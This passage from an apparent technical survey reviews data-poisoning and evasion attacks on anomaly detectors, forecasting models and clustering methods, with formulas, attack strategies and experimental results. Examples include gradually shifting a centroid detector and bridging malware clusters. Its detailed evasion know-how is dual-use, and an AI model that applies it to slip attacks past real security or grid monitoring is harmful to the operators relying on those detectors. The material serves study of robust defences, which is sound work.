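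ANTIDOTE also did better against slow poisoning. With 2% growth a week, it missed fewer than 20% of floods after ten weeks, while the PCA detector missed more than half. Faster attacks eventually failed because ANTIDOTE discarded more of the added traffic as the volume grew, so the share of missed floods peaked after a few weeks and then fell. A patient adversary would therefore choose slow growth, which ANTIDOTE's screening mostly let through. Under the slow schedules, the share of missed floods kept rising, although it seemed to level off eventually.

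The high breakdown point explains only part of this protection, because the adversary can add traffic to more than a minority of slots. The random attack added traffic to about half of them. If the adversary in the example adds 10 units to half of the slots, the standard deviation is 5.1 and the scaled MAD is 7.4, so the robust measure is now the more distorted one. Random additions were about as effective against ANTIDOTE as against PCA, though they did much less harm than the informed attacks did to PCA. This adversary fits the bounded-perturbation model better than a limit on the contamination fraction, because the total volume of extra traffic constrains the attack more than the number of affected slots does.

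The all-seeing adversary was the most dangerous to PCA but the least effective against ANTIDOTE. However, the Berkeley group had optimised that attack against PCA, and they left open what the worst attack on ANTIDOTE would be. A fair test would let the adversary optimise its attack against the MAD. The experiments also poisoned only one flow at a time, and one flow at the Washington site remained moderately exposed under both detectors. ANTIDOTE had no proof of how much damage an adversary could do. Later versions of robust PCA would provide such proofs.

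### Dragging a centre

A centroid detector flags points outside a fixed radius around the mean of its data. The online version keeps updating the mean, using only the points it accepts. This detector is simple enough to analyze with proofs, and Marius Kloft and Pavel Laskov's *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* calculates how far an adversary can move the mean. The paper assumes that the detector starts with clean data and that the adversary knows the current model and can add points but not change existing ones. The adversary wants the detector to accept a particular point that lies outside the radius.

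Let c₀ be the original centre, R the radius, and a the direction from c₀ to A, as a vector of length one. After i steps, the displacement of the centre in radii is

Dᵢ = (cᵢ − c₀)·a / R.

The detector accepts A once the displacement reaches ‖A − c₀‖/R − 1. It rejects any false point outside the radius, so such a point has no effect. Of the points it accepts, the one on the edge in the direction of A moves the centre furthest. The best attack therefore places each false point one radius from the current centre, in the direction of A, and the centre moves towards A each time.

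The size of each step depends on the detector's memory. If it averages everything it has ever accepted, starting with n clean points, the i-th false point has a weight of 1/(n+i). The displacement is then

Dᵢ = 1/(n+1) + … + 1/(n+i) ≤ ln(1 + i/n).

To move the centre by D radii, the adversary needs at least n(eᴰ − 1) points, a number that grows exponentially with the distance. Nelson and Joseph had obtained this reassuring result in 2006. But a detector that never forgets responds less and less to legitimate change, so many detectors limit their memory to n points. A new point then always has a weight of 1/n, and

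Dᵢ = i/n.

Suppose a warehouse detector has a centre of 20 degrees, a radius of 10 and a memory of ten readings. It accepts a false reading of 30, which moves its centre to 21. It then accepts 31, which moves the centre to 22, and so on. After 43 such readings the centre is at 63 degrees, and the detector accepts 73 as normal. With unlimited memory, moving the centre that far would take at least 727 readings.

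The formula i/n is exact if the detector makes room for each new point by removing an amount equal to the current mean, and holds on average if it discards a stored point at random. Discarding the stored point nearest to the new one preserves the variety of the data, but in Kloft and Laskov's simulations with 100 stored points, the centre still moved at a steady rate, and faster in higher dimensions. In 100 dimensions, this rule was less secure than removing the mean.

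They also attacked the nearest-point rule using 250 real stored web requests and 20 known exploits (inputs that make a vulnerable program run an attacker's code). The adversary succeeded after replacing 2% to 35% of the stored requests.

### When genuine data pull the centre back

So far the adversary has supplied every new point. If the adversary controls only a share ν of them, the genuine points pull the centre back toward its original position. A false point moves the centre forward by 1/n radii, while a genuine point moves it back by D/n on average. The two effects balance when ν = (1−ν)D, so the expected displacement never exceeds

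D = ν/(1−ν).

This limit on the centre's displacement is 0.05 radii when 5% of the new points are false, 0.25 when 20% are, and one full radius when half are. An attack that needs a larger displacement should fail however long it lasts. With a 5% share and a long memory, the centre moves 61% of the way to the limit after n new points and 94% after 3n.

The detector's fixed radius limits how far each point can pull the centre, much as a bounded function does in an M-estimator. An ordinary mean has no such limit. The protection depends on the radius staying fixed and on the first centre being clean. Kloft and Laskov note that updating the radius from the data would let an attacker poison the radius too.

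The calculation also assumes that the detector accepts every genuine point, wherever the centre has moved. If half of the new warehouse readings are false, the formula allows the centre to reach 30 degrees. But a detector centred there would accept only readings from 20 to 40 and reject the five coldest of the original ten. Those readings would no longer pull the centre back, so it would move further than the formula predicts.

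Kloft and Laskov therefore add a limit on false alarms. If the detector rejects more than a share α of genuine points, the operators restore a safe earlier state. For genuine data that are symmetric along the direction of attack, the expected displacement is then at most

[ν + α(1−ν)] / [(1−ν)(1−α)].

With ν = 5% and α = 0.5%, the limit is 0.058 radii, compared with 0.053 if the detector never rejected a genuine point. These limits apply to the expected displacement. Random variation can move the centre further when the memory is short, as in the warehouse, but this variation shrinks as the memory grows and α approaches zero.

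For the 20 web exploits, the calculated share of requests that an adversary would need to supply ranged from 5.5 to 15.2%. Simulations agreed well with these predictions. The exploit with a predicted threshold of 15.2% succeeded when the adversary supplied 16% of the traffic and failed at 14%. The easiest exploit, predicted to need 5.5%, succeeded at 6% and failed at 4.5%. The thresholds were this low because the exploits lay only 6 to 18% of a radius outside the boundary. Sending 5% of all requests may be impractical on a busy website, but on a quiet one it may mean only a few requests an hour.

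In these experiments, a false-alarm limit of 0.5% was high enough for normal operation. A much lower limit would keep switching off the updates, so the detector could not follow legitimate change. Operators also need a way to estimate the false-alarm rate without labels, which is easier when they can assume that nearly all traffic is genuine.

### Retrained neural detectors and unoptimised contamination

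Gradual poisoning sometimes fails against more complex detectors. Kravchik and Shabtai (2020), in *Can't Boil This Frog*, attacked an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input, reconstructs it, and raises an alarm when the reconstruction is poor. The network monitored industrial sensors and was periodically retrained on new data that had raised no alarm. The adversary knew the network's weights and retraining schedule, and could falsify sensor readings step by step.

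On synthetic data, the poisoning hid only a limited range of attacks. On data from SWaT, a water-treatment testbed, it failed for all ten attacks that Kravchik and Shabtai considered relevant. Unlike the centroid bounds, this result covers only the two methods they used to generate false readings, so a better method might succeed.

A later benchmark on the same testbed shows how much the choice of false data matters. In *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026) added recorded attack readings to the supposedly normal training data of 11 detectors, in amounts equal to 1 to 10% of the clean training set. They chose the readings either at random or by closeness to the average normal reading. In a third test, they added noise to normal readings instead. The table gives F1 scores for five of the detectors. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and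 falls with both missed attacks and false alarms.

| Detector | F1 after clean training | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|
| Local outlier factor | 0.88 | 0.66 |
| Distance to the fifth-nearest training point | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| PCA | 0.81 | 0.05 |
| Isolation forest | 0.73 | 0.00 |
| Minimum covariance determinant | 0.73 | 0.13 |

The detectors that compare each reading with its nearest neighbours were among the best on clean data and the worst on contaminated data. With 1% contamination, the F1 score of the fifth-nearest-point detector fell from 0.85 to about 0.34. A few attack readings in the training set are enough to give similar attacks close neighbours. The test may exaggerate this effect, because random splitting could put consecutive readings from one attack into both the training and test data.

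PCA, by contrast, lost little performance. This is consistent with the Berkeley experiments, because Ozbek and colleagues did not choose the contamination to turn the normal subspace toward a particular attack. They also set every alarm threshold on clean, labelled data, which many operators lack. The minimum covariance determinant, a high-breakdown estimator, lost more than ordinary PCA, but they ran it with default settings and a subsample of the data, so the comparison is weak evidence about robust estimation in general.

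Another approach is to clean the training data before fitting any detector. In *Self-contained Data Cleaning for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection*, Masakuna, Yacine and colleagues (2026) briefly train an autoencoder and record its reconstruction error on each point as training proceeds. They then remove the points whose error curves are unlike most others, without needing to know the contamination fraction. Across eight detectors and ten data sets, this cleaning raised F1 by 11.2% on average. The method relies on contaminated points being sparse in the space of error curves, so an adversary could try to defeat it by adding many similar false points.

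## Exponential smoothing and load forecasts with falsified history, 2010–2026

Before 2010, forecasters who used exponential smoothing rarely cleaned their data first. The method gives old values less and less weight, so a single bad value eventually stops mattering. Gelper, Fried and Croux showed in *Robust Forecasting with Exponential and Holt–Winters Smoothing* (2010) that this protects forecasts only weakly. In one of their simulations, false values in 5% of the data made the mean squared forecast error 18 times as large.

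### One false value in the level, the trend and the season

Simple exponential smoothing keeps a level ℓ and updates it with each new value y:

ℓₜ = λyₜ + (1−λ)ℓₜ₋₁.

The latest level is the forecast for every future period. With λ = 0.3, an error of 100 in the latest value moves all these forecasts by 30. The same error five periods earlier moves them by about 5. A larger λ increases the initial effect and speeds up the recovery, but the effects on successive one-period forecasts always add up to 100.

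Holt's version for series with a trend adds a slope b:

ℓₜ = λ₁yₜ + (1−λ₁)(ℓₜ₋₁ + bₜ₋₁)

bₜ = λ₂(ℓₜ − ℓₜ₋₁) + (1−λ₂)bₜ₋₁.

The forecast for h periods ahead is ℓₜ + hbₜ. With λ₁ = 0.3 and λ₂ = 0.2, the false value adds 30 to the level and 6 to the slope. The next-period forecast is 36 too high, and the twelve-period forecast is 102 too high, more than the error in the false value. Genuine values then bring the level back down, and the falling level makes the slope too low. Seven periods after the false value, the twelve-period forecast is 16 too low.

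The full Holt–Winters method also keeps a seasonal term for each month, which it updates with a weight λ₃. With λ₃ = 0.1, the false value adds 7 to the term for its month, and this error reappears in the forecast for the same month a year later. Each monthly term is updated only once a year, so the error then shrinks by about 7% a year.

False values also distort the weights, because forecasters usually choose weights that minimise squared one-period forecast errors. In the simulation with the 18-fold error, the average λ₁ fell from 0.36 to 0.14, which makes forecasts slower to follow real changes.

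### Clipping each value around its forecast

Gelper and colleagues' robust method replaces each value yₜ with a cleaned value before the ordinary update:

y*ₜ = ŷₜ + σₜψ((yₜ − ŷₜ)/σₜ).

Here ŷₜ is the forecast made one period earlier, σₜ is the typical size of a forecast error, and ψ is Huber's function with k = 2, so a value more than 2σₜ from its forecast is pulled back to 2σₜ from it.

The scale σₜ must itself resist outliers. With rₜ for the forecast error yₜ − ŷₜ, the method updates it by

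σₜ² = [0.2ρ(rₜ/σₜ₋₁) + 0.8]σₜ₋₁²,

where ρ rises to 2.52 for an error of two scales and stays there for anything larger. The method also starts from medians and selects λ₁ and λ₂ with a similarly bounded measure of the forecast errors.

Cipra proposed a robust version based on M-estimation in 1992. Croux, Gelper and Fried (2008) worked on its recursive formulas in *Computational Aspects of Robust Holt-Winters Smoothing Based on M-Estimation*. Cipra's scale has no upper bound. With the same weight of 0.2, it is 0.25|rₜ| + 0.8σₜ₋₁, so clipping errors at twice the scale sets a limit of at least 0.5|rₜ|. At least half of any false error would therefore remain after clipping, however large the error was.

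Gelper and colleagues simulated 1,000 series with a drifting trend and forecast the 101st value of each. The ordinary noise had a standard deviation of 1. In the corrupted series, 5% of the noise terms came from a distribution with a standard deviation of 20 or from one centred on 20. The table gives the mean squared forecast error.

| Method | Clean data | Wide errors | Errors near +20 |
|---|---|---|---|
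| Ordinary Holt smoothing | 1.76 | 7.00 | 32.26 |
| Deleting values beyond two standard deviations of a local trend line, then smoothing | 1.84 | 2.43 | 10.34 |
| Cipra's method | 1.79 | 3.92 | 29.85 |
| Clipping with Cipra's scale | 1.83 | 2.65 | 16.96 |
| Clipping with the robust scale | 1.86 | 2.10 | 2.21 |

The robust scale matters most when the false values are all too high or all too low, as an adversary's usually would be. Deletion also works badly on clean data from an ARIMA model, which a straight line fits poorly even over short stretches. It raised the error from 1.58 to 4.25, while robust clipping raised it only to 1.67.

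The method also did well on the telephone series that Muler and colleagues used, in which a price promotion raised sales in two months near the end. Over the next five months, the mean squared error was 2,423 for ordinary smoothing, 174 after deletion and 37 for robust clipping. The high sales were real, so ignoring them improved the forecasts only because the promotion ended.

### What an adversary can do under the clip

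These formulas limit the damage from one false value. The scale can grow by at most 14% in one step, so a clipped value lies at most 2.28σ from its forecast, where σ is the scale before the value arrived. With λ₁ = 0.3, the false value moves the level by at most 0.69σ compared with a value that matched the forecast. If λ₂ is also set to 0.2, the forecast twelve periods ahead moves by at most 2.3σ.

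The cap protects much less against a run of false values. Suppose an intruder feeds a simple smoother with λ = 0.3 ten readings in a row, each just inside the current limit, so the method clips none of them. Each reading widens the limit by 14%, so the level rises by about 13σ, compared with 6σ if the scale stayed fixed.

Scattered false readings shift the level less, because the genuine readings between them pull it back. The balance is roughly what Kloft and Laskov found for centroid detectors, with two scales in place of the radius. If one reading in ten is false, the level settles about 0.22 scales too high.

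The robust method cannot distinguish a genuine change from a run of false values. If the true level jumps by 10σ and noise is negligible, the ordinary forecast is 1.7σ too low after five readings, and the robust one is 5.5σ too low. The ordinary forecast comes within 1σ of the new level after seven readings, and the robust one after ten. A limit that did not widen would slow the intruder, but it would also delay this recovery. Gelper and colleagues acknowledge that the method loses accuracy after level shifts and leave structural breaks to later research.

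### Electricity forecasts trained on falsified loads

In load forecasting, the prediction of electricity demand, most early work on bad data concerned small random outliers. *Benchmarking robustness of load forecasting models under data integrity attacks* (Luo, Hong and Fang, 2018) considered deliberate falsification. Inflating the recorded loads can make a power company buy too much electricity, and lowering them can cause shortages or blackouts.

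One study trained four models on hourly loads from a 2012 forecasting competition after multiplying the loads by random factors. Hong (2017), in a post with the same title as the study, summarises the ranking for forecasts one year ahead. Support vector regression, which ignores small errors and penalises larger ones in proportion to their size, was the most robust. Least-squares regression came close behind, followed by a neural network and then fuzzy regression. None of the four gave satisfactory forecasts under large-scale falsification.

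*Robust regression models for load forecasting* (Hong, 2018), a follow-up by the same team, reports that two reweighted least-squares methods and L1 (least-absolute-deviations) regression all beat the earlier models, and that L1 regression did best.

Luo, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *A robust support vector regression model for electric load forecasting*, tested heavier falsification. They trained models on two years of hourly data and forecast a third, uncorrupted year. They raised the load in a random share of the training hours by a random percentage, drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 50 percentage points. Their own model first fits an L1 regression, then gives less weight to hours whose absolute residuals are far from the median. The table shows the forecasts' average percentage error over ten repetitions.

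| Hours falsified | Average increase | Least squares | Reweighted least squares | L1 regression | Support vector regression | Weighted support vector model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 5.2 | 5.3 | 5.3 | 6.3 | 5.4 |
| 40% | 50% | 17.4 | 5.2 | 5.2 | 6.9 | 5.3 |
| 50% | 25% | 11.0 | 5.5 | 5.2 | 6.8 | 5.3 |
| 50% | 50% | 22.7 | 10.4 | 6.0 | 8.9 | 5.6 |
| 50% | 75% | 35.0 | 28.2 | 9.6 | 14.3 | 5.8 |
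| 60% | 50% | 27.4 | 21.9 | 10.4 | 12.9 | 5.8 |
| 70% | 50% | 32.5 | 29.2 | 20.6 | 19.8 | 9.6 |
| 90% | 50% | 42.0 | 41.0 | 39.6 | 37.3 | 32.1 |

Least squares fits the average inflation in the loads. Raising 40% of the loads by an average of 50% raises the mean load by 20%, and the forecast error is 17.4%. In every falsified row, the error is within about three percentage points of the share of loads raised multiplied by their average increase.

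L1 regression does well here partly because the model predicts each load from the long-term trend, the calendar and the temperature, without using earlier loads. A false load therefore corrupts only one row of the data, compared with p+1 rows in an autoregression of order p. It also leaves the predictors unchanged, so it can't distort the fit by introducing extreme predictor values.

Some methods still work when half or more of the data are false, partly because not all of the false loads are too high. With an average increase of 50%, about one in six of the supposed increases is actually a decrease, which offsets part of the upward pull. At 60% falsification, the raised loads make up just over half of the data, and the error of L1 regression has risen sharply. The weighted model stays accurate at higher levels of falsification because the false loads are scattered over a wide range while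 the genuine ones lie close together.

### Random and chosen falsification

An adversary would not scatter the false loads like this. If someone raised 60% of the loads by exactly 50%, the false values would form the larger and equally tight group, and a method that follows the majority would fit them. Consistent with this, Luo and colleagues found that with 70% of hours falsified and an average increase of 50%, halving the spread of the increases from 50 to 25 percentage points raised the weighted model's error from 9.6% to 28.3%.

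The effect of falsified data also depends on which hours an intruder changes. The hottest afternoons make up perhaps 2% of the hours in a two-year history. An intruder who falsifies 60% of those afternoon hours alters only 1.2% of the data but most of the evidence about demand in extreme heat. Even L1 regression could then overestimate the summer peaks, though the effect would vary because the fit in hot weather also depends on other hours.

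Liang, He and Chen (2019), in *Poisoning Attack on Load Forecasting*, searched for damaging falsifications in data from the same competition. They used a formula to estimate the poisoned regression without refitting it, so they could try many candidates quickly. The poisoning they found corrupted the forecasting model even when an outlier detector screened the data. The tables of random multipliers therefore show how the methods cope with widespread accidents or a careless intruder, but not the most harm a careful intruder can do.

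Most defences in this literature were tested only on simple attack patterns. In 2019 Jiao, Tang and colleagues, in *Ensuring Cyberattack-Resilient Load Forecasting with A Robust Statistical Method*, modified Huber's regression to give less weight to a fixed share of the largest residuals. The modified version beat the classic one when the falsification was widespread or large. They tested it on random multipliers and on ramps, in which the false loads drift away from the true ones and back, and acknowledged the narrow choice of attacks as a limitation. The analyst must also set the share in advance, without knowing how much the adversary falsified. *Robust regression for electricity demand forecasting against cyberattacks* (2023) found that settings chosen from the data generally did much better than fixed ones.

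The load experiments above all used genuine temperatures. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks* (2019) showed that deliberately chosen changes to a forecaster's input data can raise a power system's operating costs or force it to cut off customers. When Hu and Ai (2026), in *Exogenous Dropout*, introduced random faults into the additional inputs of four neural models for electricity prices, the errors rose to 32–62% above those of a model that used only past prices. For one model, randomly blanking whole inputs during training cut the increase under added noise from 32% to 3%.

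### Neural forecasters under small chosen changes

Time-series foundation models train on many series, then forecast a new one from its recent history without refitting. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues attacked six of them in *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?* (2025). Their adversary could change a limited share of the input values, each by a limited amount, and searched for the changes that would do the most harm or bring the forecast closest to a chosen target. Small changes could reverse a predicted trend, shift a forecast in time or alter its amplitude. The most recent inputs were the most vulnerable. Exponential smoothing is also most vulnerable there, since the last five values carry 83% of the weight when λ = 0.3.

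Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting*, studied Spacetime, a neural forecaster that predicts from a hidden state it updates at each step. On clean hourly electricity data, its average error was 6.5%. The adversary had to avoid triggering an anomaly detector. Training on attacked inputs reduced the error under attack by at most 10%. One attack needed no access to the model and relied on its nearly linear response to small changes. It did at least 33% more damage than a standard gradient attack, but the gradient attack used a small step size, so it is a weak baseline.

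Both studies changed the inputs to a trained model, while Luo and colleagues falsified the training data and left the test inputs genuine. The results therefore can't show whether neural or classical forecasters are safer. A fair comparison would give the adversary the same access and the same limits against both types of forecaster.

For a classical linear forecast with fixed weights, the worst case can be calculated without an experiment. If an adversary may change every past value by at most δ, the forecast moves by at most δ times the sum of the absolute weights on those values. In simple exponential smoothing, the weights are positive and add up to 1, so the forecast can't move by more than δ. Holt's forecast twelve periods ahead also has negative weights. With λ₁ = 0.3 and λ₂ = 0.2, the absolute weights add up to about 4.2, so an adversary who raises recent values and lowers somewhat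 older ones can move the forecast by about 4.2δ. If the forecaster re-estimates λ₁ and λ₂ from the altered history, the weights change and this limit no longer holds.

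## Attacks designed against clustering and topic models, 2013–2026

By 2013, statisticians had worked out how many outliers different clustering methods can withstand. In *Is Data Clustering in Adversarial Settings Secure?* (2013), Biggio, Ariu and colleagues asked how few well-placed points an attacker needs. Security teams were already using clustering to sort malware into families, often with samples that anyone could submit. In 2008, Dutrisac and Skillicorn had sketched two attacks, one that hides points at the edge of a cluster and one that joins two clusters by adding points between them. Biggio and colleagues built a general model of the attacker around these ideas and tested it on real data.

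### The attacker's goal, knowledge and capability

Their model covers availability attacks on the whole partition, integrity attacks on particular points, and attempts to learn private facts about the people in the data. The attacker may know the data, the features, the algorithm and its settings, or only some of these. An attacker who can't see the data can often collect a similar set from the same source. The attacker can add a limited number of points but can't change other people's points. If the added points are malware samples, they may also have to keep working, which limits how far the attacker can change their features.

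Biggio and colleagues use "poisoning" only for attacks on the whole partition, which is narrower than the usual sense. To measure the damage, they write a clustering as a table Y with a row for each original point, a column for each cluster, and a 1 where the point belongs to the cluster. The attacker maximises

d(Y, Y′) = ‖YYᵀ − Y′Y′ᵀ‖,

where Y′ is the clustering after the attack. This distance is the square root of the number of ordered pairs of points that are together in one clustering and apart in the other. When two groups of 50 merge, 5,000 ordered pairs change and d is about 71. The added points don't count.

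Their second attack, obfuscation, is an integrity attack that hides the attacker's own points inside an existing cluster. The attacker can move each point only a limited distance.

### Bridging

Single linkage with a cut at height h puts two points in the same cluster if a chain of points connects them with no step longer than h. Suppose an analyst cuts at 1.1, and two groups lie 3 apart at their nearest points. If an attacker adds two evenly spaced points in the gap, every step across it is 1 long and the groups merge. One added point would not be enough, because it would leave a step of at least 1.5.

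The two added points have the same effect however large the groups are. They make up 2% of the data when each group has 50 points and 0.02% when each has 5,000, so the fraction of added points that the method tolerates tends to zero as the dataset grows. If the groups are equally large, both dissolve by Hennig's definition.

Lowering the cut may not help. If neighbouring points within each group also lie 1 apart, any cut low enough to break the bridge also splits the groups into single points.

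Biggio and colleagues looked for good positions along the links that the cut had severed. Producing k clusters severs k − 1 links, and the midpoint of each is a candidate. The attacker adds the candidate that does the most damage, clusters again, and repeats. One version estimates damage in a way that favours links between large clusters, even if bridging them takes several points.

After each point was added in the experiments, the algorithm used the cut that came closest to the original clustering. An analyst would need to know the original clustering to do this, so a realistic rule could only have done worse against the same points. The clusters fragmented because the algorithm kept lowering the cut to undo mergers.

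| Data | Original points | Added share | Clusters before | Clusters after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial, two-dimensional | 80 | 20% | 4 | 7–14 |
| Malware | 475 | 5% | About 9 | 20–25 under the strongest attacks |
| Handwritten 0s, 1s and 6s | 990 | 0.2% | 3 | 100, the most allowed |

For the digits, 0.2% is two images. Each image has 784 pixels, and in that many dimensions, even images of the same digit tend to lie far apart. The two halves of a bridged link can then be shorter than many links within a cluster, which would explain why the clusters broke up so quickly. Random points had no effect on the malware or the digits because each point became its own cluster.

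In the obfuscation experiment, the attacker altered 100 images of the digit 3 so that they would join the cluster of 6s. Moderate changes worked, and the images still looked like 3s. With larger changes, some of the images separated from the 6s again, because the images that had linked them to the 6s had moved too close to the 6s to connect the rest.

### Merging malware families

*Poisoning Behavioral Malware Clustering* applied bridging to Malheur, an open-source tool that groups malware by the system calls it makes when run in isolation. The attacker could only add calls to a program, because removing them might break the malicious code. This ruled out exact midpoints, so the attack started from one of the two samples at the ends of a link and added calls from the other until the new sample was about equally far from both.

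The researchers calibrated the cut on half of the 3,131 samples and attacked the other half. With the cut fixed, the clusters merged instead of fragmenting. Adding 2% false samples (about 30) reduced 40 clusters to 5, and adding 5% left a single cluster, while random additions again had no effect.

The attack was weaker on 657 newer samples from five families. It stalled before all the clusters had merged, because the best available bridges were too far from the clusters on both sides. Still, the distance d reached 250 for 329 samples, meaning that about 58% of all pairs had changed. The paper suggests that having fewer features limited the attacker, but the two collections had 78 and 85 features, so this can hardly be the whole explanation.

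### Why trimming misses the bridge

Trimmed k-means can miss a bridge of two false points, even though it usually removes 5 or 10% of the data, which is far more than two points. It removes the points farthest from their nearest centre, and the bridge points may not be among them. Suppose two clusters have the same number of points, one spread over a disc of radius 10 and the other over a disc of radius 3, with a gap of 3 between their edges. The two bridge points lie about 4 and 5 from the centre of the small disc, while a tenth of the large disc's points lie more than 9.4 from its centre. Trimming 5% of the data therefore removes points from the edge of the large disc and leaves the bridge in place.

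Trimmed k-means itself would lose little here, because two points barely move a centre. The problem arises when an analyst trims the data and then runs single linkage, perhaps because the clusters have shapes that k-means can't fit. A bridge point is suspicious because it has few neighbours, not because it is far from a centre.

### Chains through DBSCAN

DBSCAN, a popular density-based method, joins core points that lie within a set distance of each other. A core point has at least MinPts points within that distance, counting itself. With MinPts at 3, a simple chain of points can still connect two clusters, because each point in the chain has a neighbour on either side.

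Crussell and Kegelmeyer (2015), in *Attacking DBSCAN for Fun and Profit*, attacked AnDarwin, a tool that finds plagiarised Android apps. AnDarwin represents an app as a set of code features and treats two apps as neighbours if their Jaccard similarity is at least T. To connect two equally large apps with no features in common, the attacker builds a chain of false apps, each of which replaces a share x of the previous one's features. Consecutive apps then have a similarity of (1−x)/(1+x). Setting this equal to T gives a chain of

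(1+T)/(1−T) − 1

false apps. At T = 0.8 that is 8.

Raising MinPts makes the chain longer because each point needs more neighbours. Crussell and Kegelmeyer show in *Attacking DBSCAN for Fun and Profit, Supplementary Material* that with MinPts at 5 the formula uses √T instead of T. The chain then takes 17 false apps, plus up to ten more to turn the apps at its ends into core points. This number still doesn't depend on how many apps the clusters contain. Stricter settings would also make AnDarwin miss plagiarised apps.

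Crussell and Kegelmeyer tested the attack on 273 clusters containing 1,394 apps, and a small number of mergers greatly reduced the accuracy of plagiarism detection. They call this a confidence attack because an analyst who keeps investigating false alarms may abandon the tool.

The defenders trained a classifier to recognise false apps from several measures of how outlying each app is, using training data that contained bridges they had built themselves. Training on only five such mergers restored accuracy almost completely when the attacker merged clusters in random order. Recovery was less stable when the attacker started with the clusters that had the most original apps. In both tests the defenders trained on the attacker's merging order, which they would be unlikely to know in practice.

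### One altered point

Biggio and colleagues expected methods based on averages, such as k-means and Ward's method, to resist poisoning better than single linkage. Ward's method is a form of hierarchical clustering that, at each step, merges the two clusters whose union adds least to the total squared distance between points and their cluster centres.

Chhabra, Roy and Mohapatra (2019), in *Suspicion-Free Adversarial Attacks on Clustering Algorithms*, attacked clustering algorithms by altering a single point. They took the point in one cluster nearest the centre of the other, then searched for the change to it that made the most points switch clusters. The search uses only the algorithm's output, so the attacker doesn't have to know which algorithm produced it.

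To keep the altered point from looking like an outlier, they used the Mahalanobis depth,

D(x) = 1 / [1 + (x − x̄)ᵀS⁻¹(x − x̄)],

where x̄ is the mean and S the covariance matrix. The depth is 1 at the mean and falls toward zero for outlying points. They added up the depths for the two clusters and, for data with many columns, took the lowest value over the columns. The altered point had to stay above the lowest tenth of the data on this measure.

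| Method | Data | Points | Points that switched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ward | Small digit images, 4 and 1 | 363 | 24 |
| Ward | Small digit images, 9 and 8 | 354 | 21 |
| Ward | MNIST digit images, 4 and 1 | 400 | 11 |
| Ward | MNIST digit images, 3 and 2 | 400 | 2 |
| k-means | Hand postures | 400 | 5 |
| k-means | Wheat kernels | 140 | 2 |

The counts for k-means include the altered point, so only four other points switched clusters in one case and one in the other. Chhabra and colleagues proved that altering one point can make others switch under k-means, but the effect is usually small. Moving one of n points shifts a centre, and with it the boundary between the clusters, by an amount of order 1/n. As n grows, the boundary crosses a thinner strip, but the strip holds more points per unit of width, so the number of points that switch stays about the same and their share of the data tends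 to zero. An exception is data with two almost equally good solutions, such as the three groups at 0, 10 and 20, where a small change can move a whole group to another cluster.

Ward's method probably suffers more because one altered point can redirect an early merger, and everything merged later follows it.

The altered images were also more conspicuous than the depth suggests. Cinà, Torcinovich and Pelillo (2020), in *A black-box adversarial attack for poisoning clustering*, found that some pixels were brighter than the image format allows, so a simple range check would have caught the images. When they capped these values at the legal maximum, the number of switched points fell from 24 to 21 for the small 4s and 1s, and from 11 to 9 for the MNIST 4s and 1s.

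### Searching without knowing the algorithm

Cinà and colleagues used a genetic search that keeps a pool of candidate changes to the data. It combines the latest candidate with an earlier successful one, adds random variation, and queries the clustering algorithm to test the result. The score rises with disagreement with the original clustering and falls when changes are large or affect many values. They proved that the search eventually finds the best attack, but the proof gives little indication of how well it performs within the 110 queries they allowed.

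By altering one MNIST image of a 3, the search made about 12 points switch to the cluster of 2s, compared with two points for the earlier attack. It changed about 30 pixels instead of 413, with the same limit on how much each pixel could change.

Another attack moved up to 60% of one cluster's points toward another cluster. The data included 1,600 images of boots and shirts, photographs of aeroplanes, frogs and cars, and 1,400 newsgroup posts about baseball or guns. k-means, Ward's method, spectral clustering (which groups points using a graph of their similarities) and ensembles that keep the best of several runs all got worse as the changes grew. k-means was more robust than spectral clustering on the boots and shirts. The attack on those images also worked when the attacker had planned it on a different sample from the same source.

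Reclustering all the data for each query is slow. *Sonic* (Villani, Lazzaro and colleagues, 2024) replaces the target during the search with a clustering method that can update its result when only a few points change. On 4,000 MNIST images of 0s and 4s, this made the attack about 27 times faster when the attacker altered 1% of the points, and 8 to 10 times faster at 10%.

They designed the changes to attack a stand-in for HDBSCAN*, a hierarchical algorithm related to DBSCAN, then ran other algorithms on the same altered data. The table gives the adjusted mutual information between the clusterings before and after the attack. This is 1 if the clusterings are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. The changes to each value were also larger in the two 10% columns.

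| Algorithm | MNIST, 1% altered | MNIST, 10% altered | Newsgroups, 5% altered | Newsgroups, 10% altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HDBSCAN* | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.68 | 0.49 |
| DBSCAN | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Single linkage | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Complete linkage | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.65 |
| Average linkage | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| Ward's method | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.96 | 0.93 |

After the attacker altered 1% of the points on MNIST, performance collapsed for the methods that let a chain of points join two clusters. It hardly changed for average linkage, Ward's method, or complete linkage, which measures the distance between clusters by their farthest members.

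Even the scores of 0.69 may overstate the damage, because they include the altered images. If the images are split evenly between the two digits and 400 altered images switch clusters, the score falls to about 0.61 even if no unaltered image does. Biggio and colleagues' distance avoids this problem.

A method that resists an attack designed against HDBSCAN* can still be vulnerable to an attack designed against that method. With 10% of the newsgroup data altered, Ward's method scored 0.93 under the transferred attack, but only about 0.58 when the slower search targeted it directly.

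Attackers can also target the features that neural clustering methods learn. In *Hidden Backdoor Attack on Deep Contrastive Clustering*, Zhou, Zhuo and colleagues (2026) added a visible pattern to a small share of the training images. The trained model still grouped ordinary images well but misgrouped images with the pattern.

### Rewriting topics through word counts

Latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA) is similar to clustering documents, except that each document can belong partly to several groups. It represents a topic as a list of word probabilities and a document as a mixture of topics. Since LDA uses only how often each word occurs in each document, an attacker can influence its results by changing those counts.

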